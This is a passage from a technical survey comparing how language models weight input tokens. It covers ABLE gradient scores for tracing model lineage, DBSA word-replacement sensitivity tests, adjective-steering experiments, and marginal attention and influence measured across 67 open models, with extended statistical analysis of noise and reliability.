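| Geometry of the models' document vectors | 0.815 | 0.911 |
| Probabilities the models give to fixed texts | 0.721 | 0.891 |
| Text the models generate | 0.704 | 0.893 |
| Whether the same organization released both | 0.674 | 0.561 |

A classifier that always answered "unrelated" would be right for two thirds of the pairs. Each test set had only 27 pairs, so ABLE's lead in accuracy over the document vectors is between one and two pairs. The two methods have nearly the same AUC. The test shows that importance scores contain information about ancestry, but not that they contain more than other data does.

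A smaller test is more convincing because it checks ABLE against the models' weights. The researchers took seven models whose documentation was missing, inconsistent or disputed, and found each one's nearest neighbour. In six cases, the neighbour's weights were close enough to suggest that one model derived from the other or both had a recent common ancestor. People had publicly questioned the stated origin of one of the seven, Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B. Its nearest neighbour was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the typical layer differed by only about 0.5%. Comparing the probabilities of fixed texts gave the same neighbour.

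The map also depends on the questions. Wang and colleagues split the 1,200 questions into two halves and computed the distances between models separately on each half. The two sets of distances had a Pearson's r of 0.72, which they call strong, though the sets share only about half of their variation. Distances from all the questions should be more reliable, at about 0.84 by a standard formula for doubling the length of a test.

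ABLE's numbers also predict benchmark scores well, with a Spearman's rho of 0.82 to 0.89 across five benchmarks. Removing a benchmark's own questions from the 1,200 changed the correlation by at most 0.024. However, the researchers left out only one model at a time, so close relatives of that model usually remained in the training data. The predictions may therefore depend partly on which family a model belongs to.

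None of the comparisons measures how much the tokenizer alone would reveal about how models are related. Models in one family often share a tokenizer, and ABLE's treatment of spaces can leave traces of it in the word scores. Tokenizer differences can't explain everything, because the branches in a tree of five models fine-tuned from Mistral matched the documented history, and models fine-tuned from one base normally keep its tokenizer. A useful control would score each word only by how the tokenizer splits it, and then check how much of the map remains.

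### Similar scores and similar reasoning

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, models with similar weights get similar ABLE representations. This doesn't imply that any two models with similar representations have similar weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data or objectives could also produce similar scores, and they recommend using ABLE to find pairs worth investigating, not to prove that one model derives from another.

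The scores may not accurately show which words the models used, either. Input times gradient usually missed the decisive token in the BERT models of Bastings and colleagues. Two related models could have similar gradients because they have similar weights, even if those gradients poorly predict the effect of deleting a word. The researchers repeated one test with word deletion on eight models related to or resembling Llama 2, and could again separate the related models from the independent ones. It is unknown whether the map of all 239 models would look the same with deletion scores.

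Even accurate scores show only which words matter to a model, not how the model uses them. Suppose the question is "Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more. How many does she have now?" One model adds the numbers, while another reproduces the answer to a nearly identical question in its training data. Both may give their highest scores to "3" and "4", and on questions like this ABLE would rate the two models as similar.

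## Seven models tested by replacing words

ABLE needs gradients, which users of a closed model such as GPT-4 can't compute. They see only the text it returns, so the only way to find out which words mattered is to change a word and see whether the answer changes. But a chatbot's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. If an analyst replaces "edema" with "swelling" in a medical prompt and gets a different answer, the difference might be no larger than the difference between two answers to the original prompt.

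### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba and colleagues developed Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) for this situation. Their program splits the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks, and does the following for each:

1. It takes a few close substitutes, usually three, which GPT-4 has suggested. For "accused" they were "alleged", "charged" and "indicted".
2. It collects 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each altered prompt. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, is 1, so the model draws each token according to its own probabilities.
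3. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. It computes the energy distance between the two sets of vectors.
5. It tests whether that distance is larger than chance would produce.

The energy distance compares how far apart answers are between the two sets with how far apart they are within each set. If $Y$ is the set of original answers, $Y'$ the set of answers to the altered prompt, and $\bar d$ the average cosine distance between two answers,

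$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y,Y') - \bar d(Y,Y) - \bar d(Y',Y')$$

Suppose answers differ by 0.10 on average within each set and by 0.12 between the sets. Then $E$ is 2 × 0.12 − 0.10 − 0.10, or 0.04. A word's importance score is the average of $E$ over its substitutes and over every place it occurs.

For the significance test, the program randomly divides the 80 answers into two groups of 40 500 times, computing $E$ each time. The p-value is the proportion of these divisions with an $E$ at least as large as the original $E$.

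Since the program splits the text itself, every model gets scores for the same words, and nobody has to align tokens. However, the method needs many answers. The clinical text that Rauba and colleagues use has about 55 distinct words, numbers and punctuation marks, so with three substitutes for each and 40 answers per substitute, one model must produce about 6,600 answers.

Like every replacement test, the method also depends on the substitutes. For "trading", GPT-4 suggested "market manipulation", which changes the meaning far more than replacing "using" with "utilizing". Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the answers divided by the size of the change in the word, but their algorithm leaves out the division, so a word can score highly because its substitutes were poor.

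### Correlations among the seven models

Rauba and colleagues ranked words by DBSA score for seven models and computed Spearman's rho for each pair of models. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The smallest, SmolLM, has 135 million parameters, and MagicPrompt is a small model that writes prompts for an image generator. The table starts with the models whose rankings agree best with the others on average.

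| | MagicPrompt | Llama-3-8B | SmolLM | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| MagicPrompt | | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | | | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| SmolLM | | | | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | | | | | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | | | | | | 0.04 |

The 21 correlations average about 0.15. Rauba and colleagues conclude that models differ substantially in which words they are sensitive to, and that some pairs are more alike, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with their similar architectures. The table doesn't support this example. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is 0.14, the median of the 21, and GPT-3.5 correlates more strongly with both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The highest correlation, 0.44, is between Mistral-7B and the model that writes image prompts.

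These low correlations could mean that the seven models rely on different words, or that the scores are too noisy to show what the models have in common. The later study of 67 models found high agreement, but in a different setting.

### How much of the table is noise

Rauba and colleagues don't say which prompts, how many words or how many answers they used to compute the correlations. Their appendix gives 40 answers as the default and prints four main prompts. The experiment just before this one used only the clinical text.

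If the correlations also come from the clinical text alone, each compares two rankings of about 55 items. Correlations between random rankings of that length have a standard deviation of 0.14, so about one in 20 would fall outside ±0.27 by chance, whereas four of the 21 do. The mean of the 21 correlations is more informative. It would have a standard deviation of only 0.03 if the seven rankings were random, so the observed mean of 0.15 is far above chance. The rankings therefore have something in common, though the substitutes may explain part of it. If every model received the same poor substitute for "trading", that word would tend to rank high for all of them.

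The scores therefore contain some signal, but they could still be mostly noise. Even when a word has no effect, $E$ averages slightly above zero, because the program's averages include each answer's zero distance from itself. With 40 answers per set and an average distance of 0.10 between different answers, $E$ would be about 0.005, varying slightly by chance. A ranking still puts such words in order, even though none of them has an effect.

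In the clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but the same result would be expected if the differences between words were too small to measure with the answers collected. Small effects are likely here because the text ends by naming the probable diagnosis, congestive heart failure, so replacing one symptom with a synonym is unlikely to change a model's answer much.

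The significance test is also unusually strict, because the program averages the p-values of a word's substitutes. If three substitutes had p-values of 0.001, 0.10 and 0.20, the average would be 0.10 and the word would fail the usual 0.05 threshold, even though one substitute clearly changed the answers. If a word had no effect and the three tests were independent, the average would fall below 0.05 only about once in 1,800 cases, instead of once in 20. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a word doesn't matter.

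A related experiment suggests that a test can easily miss the effect of a synonym, since it can miss even a change of role. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compared nine models' answers to a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a comedian" before it. The instructions used four medical roles and four others (a comedian, a robot from the future, a conference reviewer and a child). The non-medical roles produced a significant change in only 11 of 36 cases. GPT-4's answers changed significantly for the comedian and the reviewer but not for the robot or the child.

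Rauba and colleagues interpret a non-significant result more carefully here, as showing that the test detected no shift in meaning, not that the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. They also recommend a Bonferroni correction when testing many changes, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 55 words, the threshold would be 0.05/55, or about 0.0009. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value in this version of the test is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no word could pass. Passing would require at least 1,099 shuffles.

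The DBSA paper includes two checks, but neither measures the noise directly. The first replaces cosine distance with two other distance measures and gets similar rankings. If all three rankings come from the same answers, they share the same noise. The second increases the number of answers and finds that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuates at first and then settles down. If each larger sample contains the smaller one, the correlation would settle down anyway. A more direct check is to measure one model twice, with new answers each time, and see whether the two rankings agree.

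### Correcting for noisy scores

Suppose that each measured score is the sum of a true score, which the analyst would get from unlimited answers, and a random error. The reliability $R$ of a model's scores is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores:

$$R = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of measured scores}}$$

If the errors for models A and B are independent, they don't change how the two sets of scores vary together, but they do increase the variance of each set. A correlation divides the first quantity by the square root of the product of the variances, so it shrinks:

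$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_A\,R_B}$$

Suppose the true correlation between two models is 0.8 and both sets of scores have a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.24. Someone who saw only 0.24 would conclude that the models rely on largely different words, even though they rely on very similar ones.

The formula for comparing retrained classifiers is the special case in which the true correlation is 1. The random variation here comes from sampling the answers, rather than from the training seed as it did with the classifiers.

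To estimate a model's reliability, the analyst repeats the whole measurement with new answers and correlates the two sets of scores. If a second run is too expensive, the analyst can split the existing answers into two halves of 20, score the words separately with each half, and correlate the results. This underestimates the reliability of the full set, because 20 answers are noisier than 40. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that. If $r_h$ is the correlation between the halves,

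$$R = \frac{2r_h}{1+r_h}$$

so a correlation of 0.18 between halves means a reliability of about 0.31 for all 40 answers.

Rauba and colleagues report no such repetition. The average observed correlation across their 21 pairs of models is 0.15. The table shows what true correlation this would correspond to if all seven models' scores were equally reliable.

| Reliability | True correlation |
|---|---|
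| 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |

The data therefore fit both models that share little and models that share a great deal.

The highest correlations narrow this down a little. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so an observed 0.44 requires $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$ to be at least 0.44, unless the 0.44 is partly luck. The scores of Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt are therefore probably not among the noisiest. GPT-4's average correlation with the other six models is only 0.01. It may rely on different words, but noise could also explain the low correlation. In the role experiment, none of the medical roles significantly changed GPT-4's answers. If it also gives the same advice whichever synonym it reads, the true differences between its word scores will be tiny, and sampling noise will decide most of its ranking. GPT-4 would then seem to disagree with the other models because it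 is robust to small changes in wording.

Collecting more answers reduces the error, but slowly. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. If the reliability is 0.3 with 40 answers, it would be about 0.63 with 160, and the observed correlation in the example would rise from 0.24 to 0.51. For the clinical text, that would take 26,400 answers per model.

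When reliability is low, the correction magnifies chance variation along with the correlation. With 55 words, a single observed correlation of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.14. At a reliability of 0.3, this becomes a corrected correlation of 0.50 with a standard error of at least 0.45, which is hardly informative. The formula is exact for Pearson's r but only approximate for Spearman's rho. It also assumes independent errors, but errors from a shared poor substitute are not independent. Finding out how much the substitutes matter would require repeating the measurement with new substitutes as well as new answers.

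### Adjectives in the instructions

A larger study of black-box models also found correlations near zero between most pairs of models. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) randomly selected 100 common English adjectives and added different combinations of them to the instructions for multiple-choice questions. The 285 questions came from the MMLU test, five from each of its 57 subjects. Every model answered each question with 200 different combinations of adjectives. Malmqvist used Kernel SHAP to estimate how much each adjective changed the chance of a correct answer, and ranked the adjectives by the average size of this effect, ignoring its direction.

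The scores show which of the 100 adjectives affect accuracy when each is added at the same place in the instructions. They don't rank the words within one sentence, so two models could be affected by quite different adjectives and still rely on the same words in the questions themselves.

The five models were o3, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-R1. Spearman's rho was 0.44 between o3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI, and near zero for the other pairs, such as Phi-3 and Llama 3 (0.12) and DeepSeek-R1 and o3 (−0.04). Rho between random rankings of 100 items has a standard deviation of 0.10, so 0.44 is very unlikely to be chance. Malmqvist attributes the correlation to the two models' shared lineage.

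The most surprising result is that each model's ranking of the adjectives on one benchmark was almost uncorrelated with its ranking on another. Malmqvist repeated the experiment with Phi-3 and Llama 3 on 50 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. The correlation between the MMLU and ARC rankings was 0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama 3. Only one of the top ten adjectives was the same, which is the average overlap between two random lists of ten drawn from the same 100 words.

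Malmqvist concludes that the important adjectives depend on the task. That may be right, but noise would also make the rankings differ between tasks. Each question provides 200 right-or-wrong results for estimating 100 scores, and ARC had only 50 questions. The ARC runs also used compressed versions of the models. For Phi-3 on MMLU, the top ten adjectives account for 13% of the total effect, compared with 10% if all 100 mattered equally. With scores this close, small errors can reorder much of the list.

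Splitting the 285 MMLU questions into two halves and correlating their rankings would help separate the two explanations. If the halves agreed well but the MMLU and ARC rankings still didn't, the task would be the more likely cause. This needs no new model runs, because Malmqvist published the scores for every question.

Some of the effects are too large to dismiss. In a follow-up experiment with each model's top five adjectives, "zany" lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The drop was still 23 points when the instruction came after the question, and 12 points when the instruction was to act as an extremely zany expert.

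The evidence on OpenAI's two models is weaker. Malmqvist reports that adjectives affect them in opposite directions, with "active" lowering o3's accuracy and raising GPT-4o-mini's. In the follow-up, which included the original wording of the instruction, "active" scored +0.001 for o3 and −0.006 for GPT-4o-mini, so both signs switched. The follow-up varied only five adjectives at a time, which can change how they combine, but an effect of 0.001 is less than a third of one question out of 285. The switch doesn't affect the 0.44, because the ranking ignores signs. For the same reason, the 0.44 means only that the two models tend to react to the same adjectives, not that they react in the same way.

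### Which output the scores explain

Even perfectly reliable scores from two generative models can disagree because they answer different questions. Nguyen lists five choices that determine what a score means, and calls them together an attribution contract:

- the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what to hold fixed
- the output to explain, such as one token or the whole answer
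- the process by which the model generates text
- which tokens can receive a score

The second and last choices caused the difference in the "Le chien est noir" example. In the experiment with 120 short questions, Nguyen first scored every earlier token. The model's own answer received 29% of the total score, slightly more than the question.

This does not imply that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls that inference the self-attribution fallacy and gives the example of a model that invents a fact while summarizing a document. A heat map shows high scores on the words just before the invented fact and low scores on the document. The map only shows what helped the model predict the next token, so an analyst can't conclude from it that the document played no part. To find out which part of the document led to the error, the analyst has to keep the summary written so far fixed and score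 only the document.

Holding tokens fixed means the model still receives them as input but they aren't scored. With Integrated Gradients, they keep their real values along the whole path from the baseline to the input. When Nguyen did this for the 120 questions, the new ranking of the prompt's tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists had an overlap of 0.56. Changing which output number was explained had a similar effect. Rankings based on the logit, the probability and the log-probability of the same token had correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

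These comparisons use one model, one method and the same answers, yet the correlations are no higher than 0.63. Some of the disagreement may be approximation error. The model, OLMoE, sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and which ones it uses can change abruptly along the path. In a test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores typically differed from the total change in the output by 47%, even with 200 steps. Still, two studies that make different choices are unlikely to agree closely, even on identical models.

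DBSA explains the meaning of whole answers and scores only the prompt. The model writes new answers to each altered prompt, with nothing held fixed, so a word that changes the opening sentence can also change everything after it. The alternative is to keep the original answer and measure how much its probability falls when a word changes. Nguyen points out that the two methods measure different things. For example, if "swelling" replaces "edema" in the prompt, a model may give the same advice but write "swelling" throughout. The original answer, which says "edema", becomes much less probable, while DBSA finds almost no change in meaning.

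*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* takes the second approach with eight small models and seven prompts. It compares the probability of a response $r$ given the whole prompt $p$ with its probability when the model doesn't know token $i$:

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ without the value of token } i)}$$

To compute the denominator, the method tries every token in the vocabulary at that position and weights each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. If the response has a probability of 0.20 with the original token and 0.05 on average without it, the score is log 4, or 1.39. A negative score means other tokens would have made the response more probable.

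This avoids the noise of sampling new answers, but it requires token probabilities, which users who see only the model's text don't have. The method also depends on the tokenizer. In one prompt, GPT-Neo splits the word "Sentence" into two tokens and gives it a lower score than the models that keep it whole.

The study doesn't provide comparable evidence about agreement between models. It shows heat maps for the eight models without measuring how well they agree, and it scores each model on its own response. Two models could therefore rank the prompt's words differently just because they answered the question differently. Scoring one fixed response with every model would remove the difference in responses, as ABLE does by giving every model the same answer options.

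## Sixty-seven language models on 850 documents

Replacing words gave correlations near zero for most pairs of models. In October 2026 Maiorca and colleagues reported much higher agreement when they instead measured which tokens receive the most attention. They tested 67 models with public weights, from 38 families and many laboratories, ranging from 270 million to 117 billion parameters. The texts were 850 documents from the Pile, a large public collection, with 50 from each of 17 sources such as medical abstracts, old books, chat logs and European Parliament debates.

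Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had reported earlier evidence for this in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*. They trained an image classifier to identify a text from a picture of a model's attention, then tested it on pictures from a model not used in training. When that model was Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified the right text 27.9% of the time from attention rollout and 52.6% of the time from a plain average of the attention weights over all heads and layers. Rollout did worse because it puts nearly all the attention on a few unimportant tokens, so its pictures look alike for different texts.

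### Attention received over a whole text

Maiorca and colleagues call their score per-token marginal attention. In a generative model, each position in the text draws on itself and on earlier positions. For one head $h$, let $A^{(h)}_{s,t}$ be the weight that position $t$ gives to token $s$, and let $w^{(h)}_s$ be the length of the vector that the head passes on from token $s$. In a text of $n$ tokens, the marginal attention of token $s$ is

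$$m^{(h)}_s = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} w^{(h)}_s\,A^{(h)}_{s,t}$$

Adding this up over all heads and dividing by the total for the text gives the tokens shares that add up to 1. The length $w^{(h)}_s$ corrects for tokens that receive large weights but contribute little, such as commas and the first token.

Suppose a model with a single head reads "Very moving film":

| | Very | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|
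| Weights from position 1 | 1 | | |
| Weights from position 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Weights from position 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average over the three positions | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Length of the vector passed on | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of marginal attention | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

"Very" has the highest average weight, largely because all three positions can draw on it, while only the last can draw on "film". After the correction for vector length, "moving" has the largest share.

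Marginal attention uses no label or answer. It covers the model's predictions at every position in the text, whereas a classifier's importance scores concern one decision. A token can score highly because it helps the model predict the next few words, even if it would be irrelevant to a question about the text.

### Removing the effect of position

Each document was a passage of 12,000 characters. Each model read at most 2,048 tokens of it, and the researchers scored only the characters that every model had read, typically about 4,800. They gave each character the score of its token, so that models with different tokenizers had scores for the same units, but this also gave long words more weight than short ones.

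Early tokens receive attention from more positions, as "Very" did, so two models would agree somewhat on any text. To remove this effect, the researchers ranked the characters by score, divided the document into 50 stretches of equal length, and subtracted each stretch's average rank from the ranks in it. They then computed Spearman's rho between two models for each document and averaged over the documents. A stretch of a typical document has about 96 characters, or some 20 tokens, so a high correlation means that both models score the same tokens above their neighbours. The procedure would also remove a real difference between models, such as one relying more on the opening of a text and another on the end.

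As a baseline, the researchers compared each model's scores for one document with other models' scores for a different document. If the correlation had stayed high, the models' agreement would have come from something all documents share.

### How much the models agree

The average correlation between two models was 0.76. The average correlation between one model and the consensus, which is the average of the other 66, was 0.87. It fell to 0.02 when the consensus was for a different document.

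The agreement depends on how closely two models are related:

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Average rho | Middle 90% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Text model and a vision model built from it | 3 | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Same family, different size | 22 | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| Same model, different pretraining seed | 225 | 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.93 |
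| Same architecture, different laboratory | 28 | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.90 |
| Different laboratory and data | 85 | 0.76 | 0.55 to 0.87 |

Models from different laboratories agree almost as well as copies of one model that differ only in their seed, but model size complicates the comparison, because the copies are mostly much smaller than the other 67 models. The copies come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which provides ten versions of a generative model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training data, so these models differ from the start of pretraining, unlike classifiers fine-tuned from one encoder.

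Seed agreement rises steeply with model size. The correlation between one version and the average of the other nine was 0.78 for the smallest models and 0.94 for the largest. Two versions of the 410-million-parameter model had an average correlation of 0.90, which is a better reference level for the census of 67 models than 0.82. The correlation of 0.76 between models from different laboratories is clearly lower than 0.90, so unrelated models differ by more than a new seed explains. The comparison isn't exact, because the seed pairs were compared on somewhat longer texts, and nobody has measured seed agreement for the larger models in the census.

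Two models can agree closely about attention and still behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice questions and measured how often models trained with different seeds chose the same answer. By the end of training, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, was only about 0.5.

Models also differ in how marginal attention is distributed across their heads. Maiorca and colleagues summed marginal attention over tokens instead of heads to get a total for each head. Each model's profile of totals was stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the documents. To compare profiles between architectures, they grouped the heads into ten levels of depth and found a correlation of only 0.37.

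Developers can save memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about earlier tokens, and the shared token scores may help them choose what to keep. The researchers used the attention of a model with half a billion parameters to help make this choice for larger models. With 15/16 of the stored data discarded, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on one long-text benchmark from 66.3 to 72.3 but lowered it on another from 40.5 to 37.1.

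### Why a model agrees better with the consensus than with another model

The difference between 0.87 and 0.76 follows from averaging. As in the study by Loncour and colleagues, the models' individual deviations partly cancel in an average, so a single model correlates better with the average than with another model. If two models correlate at $\rho$, one model correlates with the average of $k$ others at

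$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/k}}$$

Setting $\rho$ to 0.761, the average for two models, gives nearly the values that the researchers measured:

| Models in the consensus | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| 10 | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| 20 | 0.865 | 0.863 |
| 66 | 0.870 | 0.867 |

So 0.87 and 0.76 represent the same amount of agreement, but 0.76 is the figure to compare with other studies' correlations between pairs of models.

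### What the models agree about

Agreement rose slightly, from 0.867 to 0.873, when the researchers left out punctuation and spaces, so delimiters don't cause it. Leaving out the vector lengths lowered the agreement only slightly, to 0.861.

Much of the agreement remains even when the text makes no sense. Among models that use the Pythia tokenizer, the average correlation was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 when the researchers shuffled the words and 0.60 on random tokens. The scrambled texts covered fewer characters, so the exact differences are uncertain. But the correlation on random tokens suggests that models have learned to treat particular tokens in similar ways, whatever surrounds them.

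In another test, the researchers tried to predict the consensus from properties of each word, including its grammatical role, length, frequency and how predictable it was in context. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the consensus, compared with 0.88 for a single model's scores. Grammatical role was the most useful property. A shared preference for certain kinds of word therefore explains part of the models' agreement, but not all of it.

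This makes the reference level of 0.02 rather lenient. Pairing a model with a different document breaks the match between grammatical roles along with everything else. A stricter reference would average each token's score over many other documents and check how well that average predicts its score in this one. Any agreement beyond what the average predicts would have to come from the context.

### From attention to influence

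Attention weights are a doubtful guide to what changes a model's output, so Maiorca and colleagues also defined a score based on derivatives, the per-token marginal influence. Let $J_{t,s}$ be the table of derivatives that describes how every logit at position $t$ changes when the embedding of token $s$ moves slightly in any direction. The size of this table, $\lVert J_{t,s}\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The influence of token $s$ is its share of the total:

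$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t\ge s}\lVert J_{t,s}\rVert}{\sum_{s'}\sum_{t\ge s'}\lVert J_{t,s'}\rVert}$$

Like marginal attention, this covers every later prediction in the text. Unlike marginal attention, it takes the whole network into account.

The two scores should be related. In a single attention layer, a head multiplies the vector $x_s$ of token $s$ by a matrix $W$ and the attention weight $A_{s,t}$, then adds the result to position $t$. If the weight stays fixed, the derivative with respect to $x_s$ is $A_{s,t}W$, so a token with a large attention weight also has a large derivative. The length of $A_{s,t}Wx_s$ is the weighted attention in the first formula. Influence differs because it covers every direction in which $x_s$ could move and because the contributions of different heads can cancel. The researchers checked four trained models and found little cancellation. Real networks also have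 many layers, and their attention weights change with the input.

The researchers estimated the full influence score in one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its correlation with marginal attention averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. The average was 0.534 without the vector lengths, and 0.02 when the two scores came from different documents. At 0.635, the two rankings share about 40% of their variation, so marginal attention is a useful approximation to influence but can't replace it.

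The full score takes a lot of computation, so for 16 models the researchers used the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token. They reduced this gradient to one number per token by either taking its length or multiplying it by the input. The table shows the average correlations over 100 documents, with unweighted attention for the same models in the first row.

| Score | One model and the consensus | The same, leaving out the model's own family | Two models |
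|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal attention, unweighted | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Influence, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Influence, gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Most of the 16 models belong to the Pythia or Qwen2.5 families, so the middle column is the fairest estimate of agreement with unrelated models. Models agree less about influence than about attention, and how much they agree about influence depends heavily on how one turns the gradient into a number.

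### Why similar predictions imply similar influence

Developers train all these models to predict the next token, so good models end up with similar predictions. Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, two models with similar predictions must also have similar marginal influence:

1. The derivatives change gradually. When the embedding of one token moves by a distance $r$, they change by at most $Mr$, for some constant $M$.
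2. Each prediction depends on the most recent token by at least some fixed amount.
3. The dependence on earlier tokens falls towards zero as they get further away.

The theorem also requires the two models' logits to differ by at most $\delta$, both on the original text and when the embedding of any one token shifts slightly. The total difference between the two sets of influence shares then has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the length of the text and shrinks to zero as $M$ and $\delta$ do.

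The first assumption is needed because two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes. For example, $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second ranges from −9 to 11.

If the derivatives change gradually, such ripples are impossible. Suppose an embedding moves by $r$. Each model's output changes by $r$ times its slope, with an error of at most $Mr^2/2$. The two models' outputs are within $\delta$ of each other before and after the move, so the two changes differ by at most $2\delta$. Adding the two errors and dividing by $r$ gives

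$$\text{difference in slope} \le \frac{2\delta}{r} + Mr$$

A very short move makes the first term large, and a long one makes the second large. The best choice of $r$ gives a limit of $2\sqrt{2M\delta}$, provided the models still agree over that distance. If $M$ is 2, the slopes can differ by at most 0.4 when $\delta$ is 0.01 and by at most 0.04 when $\delta$ is 0.0001.

The other two assumptions extend this result from single derivatives to shares. Computing a share means dividing by the total influence, and the second assumption keeps that total away from zero. The third assumption prevents many tiny differences for distant tokens from adding up to a large one in a long text.

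The theorem doesn't explain the observed correlations by itself. It limits the total difference between two sets of shares, while the experiments compare rankings. In a text of 1,000 tokens with nearly equal shares, two sets that differ by a tiny total could still rank the tokens in completely different orders. The researchers also didn't calculate the theorem's limit for real models. Their measurements suggest that dependence fades slowly with distance, with between a fifth and a third of it on tokens more than 512 back, so the limit may be loose.

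The theorem also doesn't imply that models with similar predictions work the same way inside. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, even when no linear transformation turns one model's internal vectors into the other's. The construction relies on very large logits. If one model's logit for the right token is 20 above its logits for the other tokens, and another model's is 40 above, both give that token a probability of almost exactly 1, though their logits are far apart. Maiorca and colleagues avoid this case by requiring the logits to be close, which is a stronger condition than similar probabilities.

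### Tests of the explanation

If similar predictions cause similar influence, pairs of models with closer logits should agree more about influence. Logits are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, so Maiorca and colleagues used 26 pairs that share a tokenizer: 15 Pythia pairs, ten Qwen2.5 pairs and one SmolLM2 pair. Agreement about influence fell as the gap between two models' logits grew, with a Spearman correlation of −0.88 over the 26 pairs. Agreement about attention also fell as the gap grew within groups of pairs that use the same tokenizer, but not over all 26 pairs together.

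This fits the theorem but doesn't confirm that the predictions are the cause. The pairs overlap, since six models are enough to make 15 pairs. Two models of similar size with similar training may also make similar predictions and treat similar words as important without one similarity causing the other.

Before training, when its weights were random, Pythia-410M's marginal attention had almost no correlation with that of four trained models from other families. The correlation stayed near zero until the model predicted text better than a simple table of which token tends to follow which. It then rose quickly and reached 0.84 by the end of training. The test covered only one training run and 60 short passages, but it rules out the possibility that the comparison method itself produces the agreement, because a random network would then have agreed too.

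The shared pattern doesn't require attention either. The language models Mamba and RWKV-4 process text without attention, so they have no attention weights to measure, but one can still compute their influence scores. The influence scores of four Mamba models correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the transformers' attention consensus, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only transformer in this test. The researchers report similar agreement for two RWKV-4 models. This makes it more plausible that the pattern comes from learning to predict text than from the attention mechanism.

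The theorem applies only to influence. The step from influence to attention relies on the correlation of 0.635 and an argument that treats attention weights as fixed. The documents were mostly English, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B the link between attention and influence was weakest in the European Parliament debates, which contain a lot of text in other languages. Because of its 2,048-token limit, the study can't show whether models agree about which parts of a whole book matter.

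### Why replacing words gave such different results

Rauba and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.15 between models, about a fifth of the 0.76 for marginal attention. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Replacing words | Marginal attention and influence |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | the meaning of a newly written answer of up to 256 tokens | the prediction of the next token at every position in the text |
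| Text | probably one clinical note with about 55 different items | 850 documents of about 4,800 characters for attention, 100 for influence |
| Change to the input | close substitutes suggested by GPT-4 | none for attention, very small for influence |
| Randomness in the output | 40 random answers to each prompt | none |
| Average rho between two models | 0.15 | 0.76 for attention, 0.48 or 0.63 for influence |

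The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because both studies included Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Rauba and colleagues replaced words, these two models had a correlation of 0.25. Maiorca and colleagues don't give a figure for this pair, but pairs from different laboratories in their study averaged between 0.76 and 0.79.

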